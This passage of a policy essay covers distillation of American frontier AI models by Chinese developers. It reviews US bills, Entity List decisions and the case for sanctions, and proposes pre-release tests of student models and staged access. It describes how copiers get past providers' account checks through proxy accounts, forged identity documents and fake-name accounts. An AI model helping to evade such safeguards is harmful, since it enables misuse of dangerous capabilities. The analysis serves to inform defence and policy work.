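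*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add the whole bill to a larger package, a common way to get a stalled bill through Congress. A milder second bill, introduced in October, would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing among open-model developers that has helped the field.

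The government could have used its existing powers without waiting for either bill. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it still hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

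In November, the US added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason as a risk that they would divert advanced chips. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report that recommends, among other things, imposing costs on "illicit extraction". By early December, the US had accused several Chinese developers by name and threatened them with sanctions, but there is no sign it had punished any of them for distillation.

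### Whether penalties would work

Uren predicted in July that American measures would have limited effect, because ordinary customers in China finance the market in proxy accounts. When a provider demands identity documents, the sellers forge them or, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the check in person. Uren thought action against particular companies was more promising, and Anthropic had pointed out to senators that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. But he doubted that the administration would risk its relations with China over this, and its record since then supports him.

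Supporters of penalties base their case on the same weakness in private defences. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a lot from these campaigns and face few consequences, and that only a government can change this. It favours optional sanctions over automatic ones because the president can offer not to impose them if a company stops and makes verifiable commitments.

Other supporters worry about chips and money. FDD Action (2026), which endorsed Huizenga's bill, calls distillation a loophole in the export controls on AI chips, because a developer that can learn from American models needs less computing power. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending and then overtake when the American market falters. He gave no source for those figures. A developer that uses distillation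 also still has to pay for its own base model and reinforcement learning.

Zhipu was already on the Entity List when Anthropic caught it copying Claude on a large scale in mid-2026. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to get chips, but evidently didn't stop it from opening accounts under false names. Freezing a company's assets would hurt it more than a listing does, particularly if it is a large exporter such as Alibaba.

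Sanctions would hurt American companies too. Just Security expects customer screening to be a heavy burden for cloud providers, and foresees hard legal questions for businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It also cites research suggesting that abilities extracted by a few Chinese developers spread to others through published techniques and weights, a spread that sanctions on the original copier can't reverse.

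Penalties would also come too late to make a particular recall work. Huizenga's bill allows 180 days just to identify the copiers, while open-weight models have recently taken about five months to match the best closed ones at hacking. By the time officials published a name, anyone might be able to download a model that hacks equally well. Any benefit from penalties would have to come from deterring future campaigns.

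A change in antitrust guidance might help sooner. Just Security reports that American AI companies share little about distillation because they aren't sure what competitors may lawfully tell each other. If they could exchange the technical details of fraudulent accounts, a company that spotted a distillation campaign could warn the others the same day. US authorities cleared up a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014.

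### Testing before first public access

Copiers can start collecting a closed model's answers almost as soon as it goes on sale, as MiniMax did, and once they have, the developer can't fully undo the release. This is a strong argument for finishing the tests for dangerous capabilities before any public access.

The tests would also need to cover what a student model trained on the new model's answers could do. A developer could take three copies of the best open-weight base model. It would train the first on the new model's answers, collected through the public interface with all filters on, the second on answers from the best model already on sale, and the third on answers it generated itself. The developer would then give all three the same reinforcement learning and test them for the dangerous skill.

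Comparing the first and second students would show how much the new release adds. The third would show how much of the improvement comes from practice alone, which mattered in CTGT's experiment on financial reasoning. The training questions should include ordinary programming and maths, since Anthropic has found that these can also help a student develop dangerous abilities.

Such a test wouldn't need much computing by a frontier developer's standards. Training on the answers would take hours, and the reinforcement learning perhaps weeks. A good result wouldn't be conclusive, because a copier might collect far more answers than the testers did, or save them to train a stronger base model released later.

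The expected-harm formula given at the start offers a rough idea of how long a delay is worth accepting. The benefit of catching a fault before release is proportional to the days of harmful use it prevents. Suppose a developer can always recall a model after four days and judges that a ten-day delay for testing is just worthwhile. If harmful use would last longer than four days, the longest worthwhile delay would grow in proportion, other things being equal.

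| What happens if a fault gets through | Expected days of harm | Longest worthwhile delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recall works perfectly after 4 days | 4 | 10 days |
| 1% chance that an exact copy escapes and stays in use for two years | 11.3 | 28 days |
| The same, but an equal open model appears after five months | 5.5 | 14 days |
| Someone certainly trains a student, which does a tenth of the harm for five months | 19 | 48 days |

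The inputs are invented, and the last row depends heavily on the guess of a tenth. But the table suggests that a weak copy that almost certainly exists can matter more than a small chance of losing an exact one. Company policies put more emphasis on the risk of losing an exact copy.

The main objection to stricter tests, shown in the third row, is the marginal-risk argument again. If people can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, there is little reason to wait. For example, a long delay over what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do would have protected almost nobody if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do it too. But a developer often can't tell whether its model is more dangerous than the alternatives until it has run the tests, so this is a better argument for ending the tests early than for skipping them.

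Delay also keeps the new model from people who defend computer systems and from ordinary users. If Harrigan is right that American developers lead by 6 to 12 months, a two-month test uses up between a sixth and a third of that lead. If only one developer runs the test, it may also achieve little, because copiers can switch to a competitor's model, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards got in its way. A student test therefore makes more sense as a common requirement, which the EU's code or a law like SB 53 could include, than as one company's rule.

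### Letting a few users in first

A developer can avoid part of this choice by giving access in stages, starting with a small group of organisations it trusts. Defenders then get the model early, and anyone trying to copy it is easier to detect because few accounts have access.

No distillation attempts against Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview have been reported. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed. If a private chat group could get into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, a developer that wanted the model's answers might manage it too. The developer would probably have to collect them slowly, because millions of extra requests would stand out among those from the roughly 40 companies with access.

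Anthropic now favours restricted access for biology as well. After studying cases in which researchers used Claude on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, it concluded that filters can't reliably judge a user's intent. It calls programmes for trusted users "the only safe way" to offer frontier abilities in biology. In one 30-day sweep it found about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a strict programme would also block much harmless work.

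Restricting a model doesn't stop other developers from matching it. The House committees' report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic's restrictions couldn't stop Zhipu from learning from another American company's model.

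The five months are most useful if the first users can repair software that everyone else depends on, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A developer choosing its first users should therefore consider how quickly each could get repairs to the public, as well as whether it trusts them with the model.
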